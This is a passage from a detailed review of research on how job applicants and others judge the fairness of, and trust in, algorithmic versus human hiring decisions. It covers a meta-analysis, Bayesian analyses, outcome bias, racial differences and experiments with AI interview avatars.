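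Students who didn't get these details rated the algorithm and the human about equally. The details made the human evaluator seem fairer but not the algorithm, which left a gap of *d* = 0.50. Newman and colleagues infer that people doubt an algorithm can use the right information even when it has it. That is reasonable, but real applicants usually get few details, and students in that condition didn't rate the algorithm lower. In the abstract, they write that all five experiments confirm their hypothesis, which is too strong for this one.

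### What 53 studies show on average

Single experiments can mislead in either direction, so the best summary is *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026). A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Moritz and colleagues searched for research from January 2010 to March 2025 that compared an algorithm with a human in HR decisions, and found 53 studies with 73 separate samples, 24,578 participants and 365 effect sizes.

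Each effect is a correlation between who decided (0 for a human, 1 for an algorithm) and how people reacted, so a negative number means that people reacted worse to the algorithm. When the two groups are the same size, a correlation *r* converts to the more familiar *d* by the formula *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²). The last column combines the variation that Moritz and colleagues estimated within and between studies, after allowing for chance.

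| Reaction | Samples | Average *r* (95% interval) | Approximate *d* | Spread of true effects (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 33 | −0.13 (−0.21 to −0.05) | −0.26 | 0.23 |
| Procedural justice | 26 | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.07) | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Interactional justice | 12 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.11) | −0.43 | 0.21 |
| Trust | 21 | −0.20 (−0.31 to −0.09) | −0.41 | 0.25 |
| Attraction to the employer | 22 | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.11) | −0.32 | 0.13 |
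| Intention to pursue the job | 10 | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.04) | −0.24 | 0.12 |

Every average is negative and none of the intervals includes zero, which is the strongest evidence for the view that people find AI hiring less fair. The gap is largest for interactional justice, which covers respectful treatment and explanations, and second largest for trust. Moritz and colleagues found some sign that journals had favored negative results on procedural justice, but correcting for this only reduced the average from −0.14 to −0.11. They found no such sign for fairness, trust or attraction to the employer.

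The average effects are also small. An *r* of −0.13 means that whether a human or an AI decided explains less than 2% of the variation in people's fairness ratings. The effect in Lavanchy and colleagues' Study 1 was about seven times the average *d* for fairness, so it isn't typical.

The spread of effects explains more about why studies disagree than the average does. For fairness, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.23, nearly twice the size of the average. If they follow a bell curve, almost 3 in 10 comparisons would show people rating the algorithm as fairer. Choung and colleagues' result is therefore one we should expect when effects vary this much. Attraction to the employer is more consistent, and by the same calculation only about 1 in 10 comparisons would favor the algorithm.

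### Which conditions changed the result

Moritz and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the variation. The clearest was whether the algorithm decided alone. Reactions were negative when it did (−0.16) and close to neutral when it supported a human decision (−0.04). People also reacted worse when they were subject to an algorithm's decision (−0.14) than when they worked with the algorithm (−0.04), though this difference was significant only when Moritz and colleagues pooled all the reactions.

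Human involvement improved views of the process, such as fairness and trust, but not views of the employer, which averaged −0.13 when the algorithm decided alone and −0.16 when it assisted a person. Perhaps applicants accept that a recruiter with software can be fair, but still think less of a company that uses it. More recent work may contradict the finding about employers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which having a manager review an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organization.

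Other differences between studies seemed to matter little. Applicants (−0.14) and employees (−0.13) reacted about equally badly. HR professionals seemed to mind less (−0.07), but there were too few studies of them to confirm the difference. Reactions to screening (−0.15) and to interviews (−0.17) were similar. Whether researchers wrote "AI", "algorithm" or "automation" made no difference, so word choice probably doesn't explain why studies conflict.

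Moritz and colleagues did not test whether the fairness gap depended on the hiring outcome. Their averages combine people who were hired, people who were rejected and people who never learned the result, so they can't show whether rejection widens the gap, as in Lavanchy and colleagues' Study 2, or reverses it, as in Choi and Chao's experiments. Moritz tested this in a separate experiment. Almost all the studies also used hypothetical scenarios, and most came from the US and Germany.

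### What AI screening suggests about the employer

Applicants know very little about what working for a company is like, so they look for clues in its hiring process. Economists call this signaling. Koch-Bayram and Kaibel (2023), in *Algorithms in personnel selection, applicants' attributions about organizations' intents and organizational attractiveness*, asked what people infer when a company screens résumés with an algorithm.

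They showed 259 employed Americans the application process of a German company that supposedly wanted to expand abroad. An email told applicants that either a machine-learning algorithm or a company representative would screen their documents. People who read about the algorithm were more likely to think that the company wanted to cut costs and exploit applicants, and less likely to think that it wanted good employees or cared about applicants' well-being. They also rated the company 0.85 points less attractive as an employer on a scale from 1 to 5 (*d* = 0.96).

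It is hard to tell from this whether people disliked the company because of its apparent motives or attributed bad motives to a company they already disliked. Koch-Bayram and Kaibel therefore ran a second experiment, with 342 participants, in which they also varied the motives. They told some participants that the company's selection process was meant to control costs and get the most out of people, told others that it was meant to find quality and look after applicants, and gave the rest no motive. The controlling motive made the company clearly less attractive (*d* = 0.42). The caring motive improved its image slightly, but this may have been due to chance.

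The results give employers a reason to explain why they use AI, although a bad motive seems to hurt more than a good one helps. The results also support the idea that a low rating for AI screening can reflect people's view of the employer.

The second experiment was more realistic because participants uploaded their own anonymized résumés to what they believed was the company's site. The algorithm still made the company less attractive, but the effect was much smaller (*d* = 0.20). Realism may not be the only reason, since the two experiments also differed in other ways, including where the participants came from, and Koch-Bayram and Kaibel excluded about a third of the people in the second one for failing checks. But Newman and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, with a *d* of 0.50 among online participants judging an imaginary company and 0.11 among university staff judging a process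 that might affect them. The objection to AI seems real in both cases, but smaller than the most artificial experiments suggest.

### Do applicants stay away?

People who think AI screening is unfair may still apply. In Lavanchy and colleagues' Study 1, participants who read about the screening program gave it less than half the manager's fairness rating, but they were no less likely to say they would apply and found the job just as attractive. Perhaps they thought a good job was worth an unfair process. The instructions may also have contributed, because all participants were asked to imagine that they were interested in the job.

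Across the ten samples that Moritz and colleagues found, using an algorithm slightly reduced people's intention to pursue a job (−0.12). More recently, Wang and colleagues asked their American job seekers whether AI hiring was legitimate and whether they would apply to employers that used it. On a scale from 1 to 5, legitimacy averaged 2.85 and willingness to apply averaged 3.24. People who thought AI hiring more legitimate were usually more willing to apply (a correlation of 0.65), and only 7.8% clearly doubted its legitimacy but clearly intended to apply anyway. Most people seem a little more willing to put up with AI hiring than to approve of it.

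These are all statements of intention, and what applicants do is harder to study. *Better Together* (2025), a report on two field experiments with AI-assisted recruitment, mentions algorithm aversion as one possible reason for the pattern of applicants dropping out. In a much larger experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. The AI interviewers led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than the human interviewers did.

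If AI interviews had driven away large numbers of good applicants, offers and starts should have fallen. But human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and made the decisions, so these applicants did not face the arrangement people rate worst, in which software decides alone.

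## The view that the outcome matters more than the decider

Applicants who get the job may not care much who chose them, and rejected applicants may resent the decision whoever made it. If so, people judge a decision's fairness mostly by whether they like the result, and replacing a manager with an AI changes that judgment little. Psychologists call this tendency outcome bias and documented it in reactions to human decisions long before employers used AI.

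Job applicants rarely learn how a hiring decision was made, so they have good reason to judge it by the result, which is most of the evidence they have. Outcome bias would also fit the small average gap between AI and human deciders in Moritz and colleagues' meta-analysis.

### Students who believed a lecturer or an AI had decided

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested the idea in real courses at a German university. At the start of term, students used an online tool to rank the topics they wanted for a presentation or project. The researchers randomly assigned 39 courses to two groups. In 20 courses, the lecturer said that an AI would allocate the topics without the lecturer's input. In the other 19, the lecturer promised to do it personally, then paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. In fact, the same non-AI matching algorithm allocated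 the topics in every course. Some lecturers also told their students that the process was fair.

The researchers expected students to rate the lecturer as fairer than the AI, especially when they disliked their topic. But the 329 students rated the two almost identically on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.71 for the AI and 3.78 for the lecturer. Telling students that the process was fair made no difference either. Students who were happier with their topic gave higher ratings for fairness, trust and satisfaction, and reported less outrage.

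### What Bayesian evidence for no difference means

Most researchers in this field report a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found. A high p-value may only mean the study was too small. Esch, Fares and colleagues instead calculated Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that there is no gap.

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Here the first hypothesis is that the decider makes a difference, and the second is that it makes none. A value of 1 favors neither. The researchers counted values above 3 as evidence for a difference and values below 1/3 as evidence against one.

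The Bayes factor for fairness was 0.19, so the data were about five times as probable if the decider made no difference as if it did. Someone who started out thinking both equally likely should now be about 84% confident that there is no difference. For trust, the Bayes factor was 0.27, which brings the same person to about 79%. The fairness data were also about 11 times as probable if the gap between lecturer and AI did not depend on whether students liked their topic. The Bayes factor for a link between liking the result and thinking the process fair was about 5 × 10⁴².

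Odds of five to one are only moderate evidence. The researchers kept collecting data each semester until the Bayes factors passed their threshold, so we would expect the final values to be not far beyond it. A Bayes factor also depends on how large a difference is predicted by the hypothesis that there is one. If that hypothesis predicts a large difference, data from a small real difference can count as evidence that there is no difference.

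This matters most for trust, where the averages differed more than for fairness. The AI scored 3.84 and the lecturer 4.07, a *d* of about 0.2. In courses where the lecturer didn't describe the process as fair, the AI averaged 3.72 and the lecturer 4.13, a *d* of about 0.36. That is close to the average trust gap in Moritz and colleagues' meta-analysis (0.41). However, it comes from only 163 students, and the researchers' test of whether the assurance of fairness changed the gap was inconclusive. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the label "AI" didn't much affect how fair the process seemed, but weaker evidence that it didn't affect trust.

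The finding about outcomes also has a weakness, because nobody assigned students to good or bad results. Students rated how favorable the allocation was for them in the same survey that asked about fairness, so a student who was in a good mood or liked the lecturer might have given high scores to everything. The link was strongest for distributive fairness, which is almost the same question as favorability.

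The students also did not face a real rejection. Every student received a topic, and even a dull one was not a judgment of the student's ability. Esch, Fares and colleagues suggest that the decider might still matter when the result is very bad, and they recommend testing this.

### The same procedure seemed fairer when it gave people what they wanted

A companion study fixed one of these problems by assigning the result at random. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked 929 German adults to try out an AI system that allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences in all four scenarios and got what they wanted in two.

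Good results raised ratings of distributive fairness, trust, acceptance of the decision and willingness to use the system. They also raised ratings of procedural fairness, although the procedure was the same whether or not people got their choice. This is better evidence of outcome bias than the students' ratings, because only chance determined who got a good result in which scenario.

Explanations, by contrast, made no difference on average. A third of the participants got no explanation of the AI's decision, a third read a short summary of the factors it had used, and a third saw a technical description with a diagram of a neural network and a table of other people's preferences. The researchers expected the short summary to work best but found strong evidence against any average effect, even among people who had just received bad news.

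The result mattered, and so did whether people thought of the task as "mechanical" or "human". Those who considered it more mechanical rated the AI higher on every measure. But the four tasks all averaged near the middle of the scale, so the differences were mostly between people judging the same task. People who are comfortable with AI may be more inclined to call a task mechanical in the first place.

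The study shows that people judge an AI by its results. It had no human decider, so it can't show whether people would judge a manager the same way, or whether the result matters more than who decides. Participants also knew that the allocations were hypothetical.

### Passing a test outweighed evidence of bias

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) tested whether people care about more than their own result, particularly when they learn that the decider treats some groups worse than others. They told 579 Mechanical Turk workers that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Workers entered their ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record, and then learned that they had passed or failed. The researchers had actually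 chosen the result at random.

Before getting the result, each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates for different groups. In one version, the rate was about 6% for every group. In the other, it was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and 6.4% for Asian workers.

Failing lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by 1.03 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and seeing the biased table lowered it by 0.40. The worker's own result also accounted for more of the variation in ratings. Adding it to a statistical model that already included bias explained about 12 percentage points more of the variation, while adding bias to a model that already included the result explained less than 2 points more.

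The comparison depends on how strong the researchers made each side. "You failed" is clear and personal, whereas a table of error rates is abstract, and workers couldn't tell whether an error helped or hurt the person concerned. A more alarming table, or a story about one person who lost out, might have narrowed the difference. Wang, Harper and Zhu acknowledge that they tested only one set of biased numbers. They also found that ratings barely varied with the result among people with more than a bachelor's degree, but there were only 70 of them.

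This study didn't have a human decider either. The closest comparison was between workers told that the algorithm made the final decision and workers told that staff reviewed its decisions case by case. Human review raised fairness ratings by only 0.09 points, which could be due to chance. It may have helped people who passed more than people who failed, but the 0.42-point difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* ≈ 0.06).

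### Why an acceptance feels better from a person

Research on customers has found a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), by Gizem Yalcin, Sarah Lim, Stefano Puntoni and Stijn van Osselaer in the Journal of Marketing Research, reports ten studies. According to *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, the researchers' summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, customers in most of the studies learned that either an algorithm or a person had accepted or rejected their application, then rated the company. The applications included ones for loans and memberships.

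Yalcin and colleagues found that customers thought better of a company when a person accepted them than when an algorithm did, but their reactions to a rejection depended much less on who had made it. Most of the managers they asked had expected customers to mind a rejection more if it came from an algorithm, and not to care who accepted them.

The researchers explain this with attribution theory and the self-serving bias. People find it easier to take credit for a favorable decision when a person makes it. A loan officer who approves an application seems to have recognized something about the applicant, who can think "I am special, and I deserve it". An algorithm seems to have treated the applicant as a set of numbers, which is less flattering.

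After a rejection, people protect their self-esteem by blaming the decider, whether it is a person or an algorithm. They can say the person was biased or the algorithm ignored what is unique about them.

Customers did not see acceptance by an algorithm as a better compliment than acceptance by a human. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*, Puntoni pointed out that they could have reasoned that it was, if algorithms are more objective than humans.

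Yalcin and colleagues also tested whether companies could make acceptance by an algorithm feel warmer. In one study, participants applied to a country club and all were accepted. Those accepted by a person named Sam liked the club more than those accepted by an algorithm, but an algorithm also named Sam, with a cartoon face, did about as well as the person. Telling customers that an employee monitored the algorithm did little to help, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked. When the company didn't mention who had decided, customers reacted as if a person had, so an applicant who receives an unsigned rejection may well assume a recruiter made the decision.

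The attribution account may also explain why Esch, Fares and colleagues found almost no difference in fairness between the lecturer and the AI. Getting a favorite presentation topic is luck rather than an achievement, so students can take little credit for it whether a lecturer or an AI assigns it. A job offer is a judgment of the applicant, so people probably care more about who made it.

### A smaller gap after rejection doesn't put AI ahead

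The account makes a specific prediction about the gap between AI and human ratings:

- **After an acceptance**, the gap is the credit people take when an AI accepts them minus the credit they take when a human does. People take less credit from an AI, so it falls behind.
- **After a rejection**, the gap is the damage done by blaming a human minus the damage done by blaming an AI. If people blame both equally easily, the two cancel out and the gap is close to zero.

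This view therefore predicts that the decider's effect depends on the outcome, but only because ratings start lower with an AI and so fall less after a rejection. It gives no reason for rejected people to prefer the AI, so at most it predicts no difference between being rejected by an AI and by a human. MIT Sloan Management Review describes customers rating the company similarly whoever rejected them. Rotterdam School of Management describes only a smaller difference than after an acceptance.

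AI would fare better than a human only if blaming the human did more damage than blaming the AI. Choi and Chao's experiments on workplace disputes suggest that it sometimes does, because people thought the AI had no emotions to bias it. Both accounts predict the same interaction, so finding that interaction can't show which account is right.

Another reason not to read Yalcin and colleagues' results as evidence about fairness is that the researchers mostly asked customers what they thought of the company, including whether they would recommend it. Someone could like a club more because its manager admitted them personally, without thinking that an algorithm would have been unfair.

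### How far this applies to job applications

None of these four pieces of research is about hiring, and the two that randomly vary the outcome and measure fairness have no human decider.

| Research | What was at stake | Human decider? | Who got good or bad results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esch, Fares and colleagues | Topics in university courses | Yes | Students rated their own result |
| Esch, Werner and colleagues | Work tasks, working time, garden plots, kindergarten places | No | Random |
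| Wang, Harper and Zhu | A qualification for online workers | No | Random |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Loans, memberships | Yes | Set by the researchers |

The qualification for online workers is the closest to a job application because it affects what work people can get. Puntoni mentioned hiring to Knowledge at Wharton, but he was describing separate, ongoing research in which people felt "a bit alienated and objectified" when an algorithm judged employees.

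Experiments that vary both the decider and the result allow a fairer test, and their results conflict. In Choi and Chao's intern dispute, the result mattered more, since losing changed the fairness ratings of both deciders by more than switching from the manager to the AI did. But in Study 2 by Lavanchy and colleagues, replacing the manager with a program lowered fairness ratings by an average of 2.7 points out of 10, compared with 2.0 for rejection. The outcome therefore does not always matter more than the decider, at least in résumé screening by a program that participants knew nothing about.

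A rejection can change what applicants think of an AI they had trusted. Becker (2026), writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes a study of job interviews with AI avatars. Participants' trust in the AI was high after the interview, whether or not the avatar shared their gender and skin color. After the researchers rejected everyone and interviewed them again, participants were more likely to believe that the AI had not judged them impartially. Those whose skin color differed from the avatar's were more likely to attribute the rejection to bias. This fits the idea that people blame whoever turns them down, but the study had no accepted group, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the rejection and how much to having more time to think.

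The attribution account's other claim, that people shift the blame for a decision equally well whether a human or an algorithm made it, seems weaker in hiring. Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier compared reactions to online job rejections from a human and from an algorithm, as summarized in a Universität Bielefeld post, *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026). People rejected by a human blamed themselves more (*d* = 0.46) and dwelt on the rejection more (*d* = 0.51). They tended to conclude that their application was weak or that other candidates were better, whereas people rejected by the algorithm more often thought they didn't match its criteria.

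So a human's rejection, like a human's acceptance, may feel more like a judgment of the applicant. If applicants find it harder to avoid blaming themselves when a human rejects them, rejection by an algorithm might hurt less, which goes beyond what Yalcin and colleagues' account predicts. People rejected by the algorithm reported somewhat fewer negative emotions immediately afterward, but the difference was not significant (*d* = 0.33, *p* = 0.07). The reported effect sizes and p-values imply a sample of roughly 130 people, and a study of that size would miss a real difference this large about half the time. Applicants who blame themselves less may still think the process was unfair, because the belief that "the computer didn't understand me" protects their self-esteem but also makes AI screening seem unfair.

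## Judging one's own rejection and judging someone else's

The hiring experiment with the clearest results in favor of AI, by Choung and colleagues, probably asked people to judge a decision about someone else. The résumé-screening experiments with results in favor of a human manager asked people to imagine being the applicant. This difference may explain the conflicting results, because an observer with nothing at stake can admire a process that treats everyone alike, while an applicant hopes the decider will notice their strengths and resents one who doesn't.

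If this explanation is right, people who have just been turned down for a job should rate AI below a human, but people reading about a stranger's rejection should not. Several researchers have put participants through some kind of application and then accepted or rejected them, which tests the first prediction better than a written scenario can.

### Trust after a simulated assessment

In *Rejected by an algorithm?*, a study in the dissertation on reactions to algorithmic decisions, Moritz and three co-authors had 483 people apply for a trainee position at a fictitious German company. Participants solved 24 number and word puzzles online while a chat assistant commented on their work, then learned in the chat whether they had passed. For a third of them, an HR manager acted as the assistant and made the decision. For another third, an algorithm did both. For the rest, an algorithm ran the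 assessment and a manager made the final decision. Half of the participants were also told the criteria: speed, accuracy, the number of vacancies and how they compared with other applicants.

Rejected participants trusted the algorithm less than the manager. The gap was a *d* of about 0.36, assuming the three groups were about the same size. Among accepted participants, the gap was about 0.15, which could be due to chance.

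The results don't establish that AI loses trust only when it rejects people, because a gap in trust can be statistically significant in one group and not in another without the two gaps being reliably different. When Moritz and co-authors tested the difference between the gaps, it could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.35). Given the standard errors, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds of a standard deviation wider after a rejection to a quarter of a standard deviation narrower. The researchers cautiously conclude that people generally trust an algorithm acting alone less than a human.

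Other effects on trust depended on the outcome. Learning the criteria raised trust among rejected participants (*d* of about 0.34) but not among accepted ones, who perhaps saw no need for an explanation. Leaving the final decision to a manager raised trust among accepted participants, even above trust in a manager acting alone (*d* of about 0.42), but made no clear difference to rejected ones. The researchers had expected a manager's final say to raise trust most among rejected participants. Both differences between accepted and rejected participants were significant only at a threshold of 0.10, looser than the usual 0.05.

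The finding about criteria also combines results for all three deciders. It suggests that rejected applicants want reasons from whoever turned them down, but it doesn't show that giving reasons removes the difference between how they judge rejection by an algorithm and by a person.

Oddly, participants who solved more puzzles trusted the decider less, whether they passed or failed, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that strong candidates are more likely to question the procedure. Strong candidates may instead have noticed something wrong, because the assistant's comments were random. On average, participants got 89% of the answers right, yet half of the comments were negative, such as "This could have been done quicker." If people expect machines to be consistent, as Jones-Jang and Park argue, random comments may have damaged the algorithm's reputation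 more than the manager's.

### Applicants who thought the work was real

For *Applicant Reactions to Artificial Intelligence Selection Systems*, a master's thesis supervised by Jennifer Wessel at the University of Maryland, Bedemariam (2022) had Mechanical Turk workers fill in a form about their skills, strengths, weaknesses and experience. The workers believed that this application could qualify them for a second task and more pay. A day later, a message told them that either an HR manager or an AI system had reviewed the application and had accepted or rejected them. There was no second task, and everyone received the same payment.

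The final sample was 309 people, of whom 191 were Black and 118 white. Their average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers more positive:

| Rating | AI, rejected | HR, rejected | AI, accepted | HR, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall fairness of the process | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.10 | 3.02 |
| Personal treatment (interactional justice) | 3.02 | 3.72 | 3.67 | 3.59 |
| Feedback | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
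| Chance to have the decision reconsidered | 2.49 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 2.82 |
| Emotional reaction | 2.95 | 3.64 | 3.72 | 3.37 |

After a rejection, AI scored lower than HR on every measure. After an acceptance, it scored slightly higher on every measure, though only the difference in emotions was statistically significant. For overall fairness, the interaction (the AI-HR difference after rejection minus the difference after acceptance) is (2.74 − 3.02) − (3.10 − 3.02) = −0.36. The same calculation for Choi and Chao's intern dispute gives +0.95 on their scale. Bad news therefore lowered the AI's rating more than the human's in this experiment, but less in Choi and Chao's.

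Strangely, people rejected by HR rated the process, on average, exactly as fair as people accepted by HR. The messages may have contributed, since rejected participants were offered a dollar for completing the survey, while accepted participants were only told about surveys to fill in before the task. But the wording was the same for AI and HR, so it can't explain why rejected participants rated the process as less fair when AI made the decision.

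The experiment also shows how an overall average can hide a difference. When Bedemariam compared AI and HR across both outcomes, the two did not differ on any measure of procedural fairness. Only personal treatment differed overall, at 3.40 for AI and 3.65 for HR.

### The gap came from Black applicants

The low fairness ratings for rejection by AI came almost entirely from Black participants. Those rejected by AI rated the process 2.62, compared with 3.08 from those rejected by HR. Among white participants the two ratings were nearly identical (2.99 and 2.94). Black participants also rated acceptance by AI higher than acceptance by HR (3.25 against 3.00), so the outcome affected their ratings much more when AI decided than when HR did.

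This limits how far the overall result applies, because Black participants made up 62% of the sample, far more than their share of American job seekers. If they had made up 15%, the same group averages would put AI only about 0.03 points behind HR after a rejection, instead of 0.28.

The evidence for the racial difference is weaker than the thesis suggests. Bedemariam reports *p* < 0.001 for overall fairness, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a *p* of about 0.05. The same pattern in emotional reactions has stronger support (*p* = 0.003). Black participants rejected by AI averaged 2.48 on emotions, compared with 3.44 for those rejected by HR.

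Bedemariam had predicted the difference for two reasons. People who expect discrimination often try to manage the impression they make, and an AI gives them less opportunity to do that. They may also have read about AI systems that work worse for Black people. The experiment can't separate the two reasons, but either one would mean that people's judgment of a decision depends on their experience of earlier decisions as well as on whether it affects them personally.

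### Calling the algorithm unbiased

University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a similar experiment by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler. Nearly 250 people completed an online application exercise, then learned whether they had been accepted or rejected for a role they wanted and whether an algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm had decided. Their fairness ratings did not seem to depend on who or what made the decision.

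That is weak evidence that the decider makes no difference. A fully crossed design with three deciders, two outcomes and two versions of the description would leave only about 20 people in each combination. A study with groups that small would usually fail to detect a gap the size of the average in Moritz and colleagues' meta-analysis.

The descriptions of the decider had a clearer effect. Piercy and Baumler told some participants that the decider had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known not to be biased. This claim helped the hiring manager and the manager who used an algorithm. But when it described an algorithm acting alone, participants rated the decision as less fair than those who had heard nothing about bias, which Piercy calls a boomerang effect.

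Piercy's explanation is that people feel a machine can't understand them, so they don't believe it can judge them fairly. The claim may instead have raised a worry that some applicants had not had. A thousand decisions also sounds like a lot of experience for a manager, but it may not for software. Whatever the reason, applicants who have just received a decision seem skeptical that AI is impartial, while Choi and Chao's participants accepted that idea without prompting.

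### Rejection by an AI interviewer

Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep Bias*, studied the most lifelike version of an AI decision. They recruited people in Britain, Germany and the United States for an online interview for a customer support job. In interviews lasting about three minutes, a photorealistic avatar greeted each person by name, asked four questions and responded to the answers, using one of OpenAI's language models. The same avatar then rejected everyone in a recorded video. The analysis covered 215 people.

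This experiment with AI avatars can't show whether opinions changed after the rejection, although the Technical University of Munich described it as showing such a change. The researchers measured trust after the interview and before the rejection, when it averaged about 5.5 out of 7. They measured fairness and perceived bias only after the rejection, so there is no earlier rating to compare. Average ratings of how fair the result was ranged from 2.6 to 2.9 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. The experiment had no human interviewer or accepted group for comparison, so we can't tell whether that is low for a rejection.

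The researchers could test whether it mattered if the avatar resembled the applicant. People whose avatar was of a different race suspected more bias, but only mildly, averaging 2.19 out of 5 compared with 1.82 for those whose avatar shared their race. People rated the result least fair when the avatar shared only their race or only their gender, at about 2.6, compared with 2.9 when it shared both or neither. Lau and colleagues suggest that a partial match invites closer scrutiny. The effect is small and surprising, and it would be unwise to rely on it before someone repeats the experiment.

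In a written comment, one participant who was surprised not to be selected said, "The interviewer told me my answers were good." Language models tend to encourage the people they talk to, so an AI interviewer may raise applicants' hopes just before a rejection. This could accidentally create the high expectations that hurt the AI's rating in Jones-Jang and Park's experiment.

### Comparing affected people with observers

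All the participants in these four experiments judged decisions about themselves, so the experiments can't show whether observers would have judged the same decisions differently. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, ran three experiments in which 1,880 Americans judged financial decisions made by an AI or a person. Depending on the group, the decision benefited the participant, harmed them or left them unaffected.

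People considered deciders who made unfair decisions in their favor more moral and fairer than deciders who made decisions that favored others or fair decisions that disadvantaged them. This self-interested bias was weaker when the decider was an AI. Miazek and Bocian link the difference to people liking AI less and thinking that it has less of a mind.

The finding fits poorly with the idea that applicants are harsher on AI because they have more to lose. If self-interest affects ratings of AI less than ratings of humans, being the person rejected should improve AI's position relative to a human's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers rate an AI and a human at 4.0 each for turning somebody down, and that being the person turned down lowers the human's rating by 1.0 and the AI's by 0.6. Rejected applicants would then give the AI 3.4 and the human 3.0.

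This conflicts with Bedemariam's results, in which the outcome changed ratings of AI more than ratings of HR. One reason might be that people had little to like or dislike about an HR manager mentioned only in two words of a message. Losing money also differs from being rejected for a job, because it need not reflect on the person. Miazek and Bocian's experiments are the best evidence here about the role of the judge, but they are not about hiring.

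The wider research gives the original explanation slightly more support. In the same dissertation's meta-analysis, Moritz sorted studies by whether the decision had a high or low personal impact on participants, which roughly matches the difference between applicants and observers. For reactions to the decision system, such as fairness and trust, the average correlation was −0.13 in the 53 high-impact samples and −0.06 in the 16 low-impact ones. People with more at stake reacted worse to algorithms, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The low-impact average is also slightly negative, so it gives no reason to expect that observers usually prefer AI.

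For reactions to the employer, the order was reversed, with an average of −0.13 in high-impact samples and −0.26 in low-impact ones. There were only four low-impact samples, and this difference could also be due to chance. In *When the Automated fire Backfires*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that consumers may think a company less ethical when algorithms make its HR decisions. An observer may therefore accept that the algorithm was even-handed and still think badly of the employer for using it.

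### Why Choi and Chao's results still differ

Choi and Chao's experiments are the main evidence against explaining the disagreement by whether people are judging their own rejection or someone else's. Their participants imagined losing a dispute, a bonus or a job, or had to do extra practice, and they rated the AI as fairer than a person. Applicants in the hiring experiments were also judging their own bad news, but they did not rate the AI as fairer.

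The table shows how these studies differ in other respects.

| Study | Who judged | What they lost | What they rated | AI compared with a human after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choung and colleagues | Probably observers | Nothing | Fairness, competence, trust | Higher |
| Choi and Chao, scenarios | People imagining a loss | Credit, a bonus, a job they held | Mostly impartiality | Higher, except after suspension |
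| Choi and Chao, clicking task | Affected people | A little time | Mostly impartiality | Higher |
| Moritz and co-authors | Applicants in a simulation | A fictitious trainee position | Trust | Lower |
| Bedemariam | Applicants who thought the work was real | A chance of more paid work | Fairness, treatment, feedback | Lower, mainly among Black participants |
| Piercy and Baumler | Applicants in an exercise | A role in the exercise | Fairness | No clear difference across outcomes |

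The results don't split by whether people imagined or experienced the bad news. Students in Choi and Chao's clicking task actually had to continue practicing, and they preferred the AI, while Bedemariam's applicants believed they had missed out on paid work and, on average, preferred HR. Both losses were small, so a realistic experiment with a job people badly wanted might produce a different result from either.

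The setting seems more important. In a dispute with a colleague, the main danger is that the manager will take the other person's side, so a decider without feelings or friends has an obvious advantage. Job applicants usually don't know who the other candidates are. They worry more that nobody will see what they have to offer, and a decider's lack of feelings doesn't help with that. This can't be the whole explanation, because the students doing the clicking task had no opponent either. But a machine can easily count clicks, so they had little reason to worry that the AI had overlooked their talents.

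The studies also told participants different amounts about how the decision was made. Choi and Chao listed the evidence that the AI or the manager would consider in the dispute, whereas Bedemariam's applicants learned only that a person or an AI had reviewed their form. An unexplained AI decision might seem more arbitrary than an unexplained decision by a manager, since people can imagine how a manager reads an application. However, more information doesn't reliably help AI. In Newman and colleagues' video-interview experiment, as in Piercy and Baumler's, it improved views of human evaluators but not of an algorithm on its own.

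Differences in the questions asked probably explain more of the disagreement than any of these. Choi and Chao asked mostly about impartiality, where people expect AI to do well. Bedemariam asked about respectful treatment, feedback and the chance to have the decision reconsidered, where people expect AI to do badly. The gap after a rejection in that study was two and a half times as large for personal treatment as for overall fairness.

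Bedemariam's participants divided along the same lines when asked who they would rather have evaluate them. Of the 285 who chose, 216 wanted HR and tended to write about being understood as a whole person and being able to communicate. The 69 who wanted AI wrote mostly about bias. One of them wanted a decision "free of emotion", which is almost exactly what Choi and Chao identified as the source of AI's advantage.

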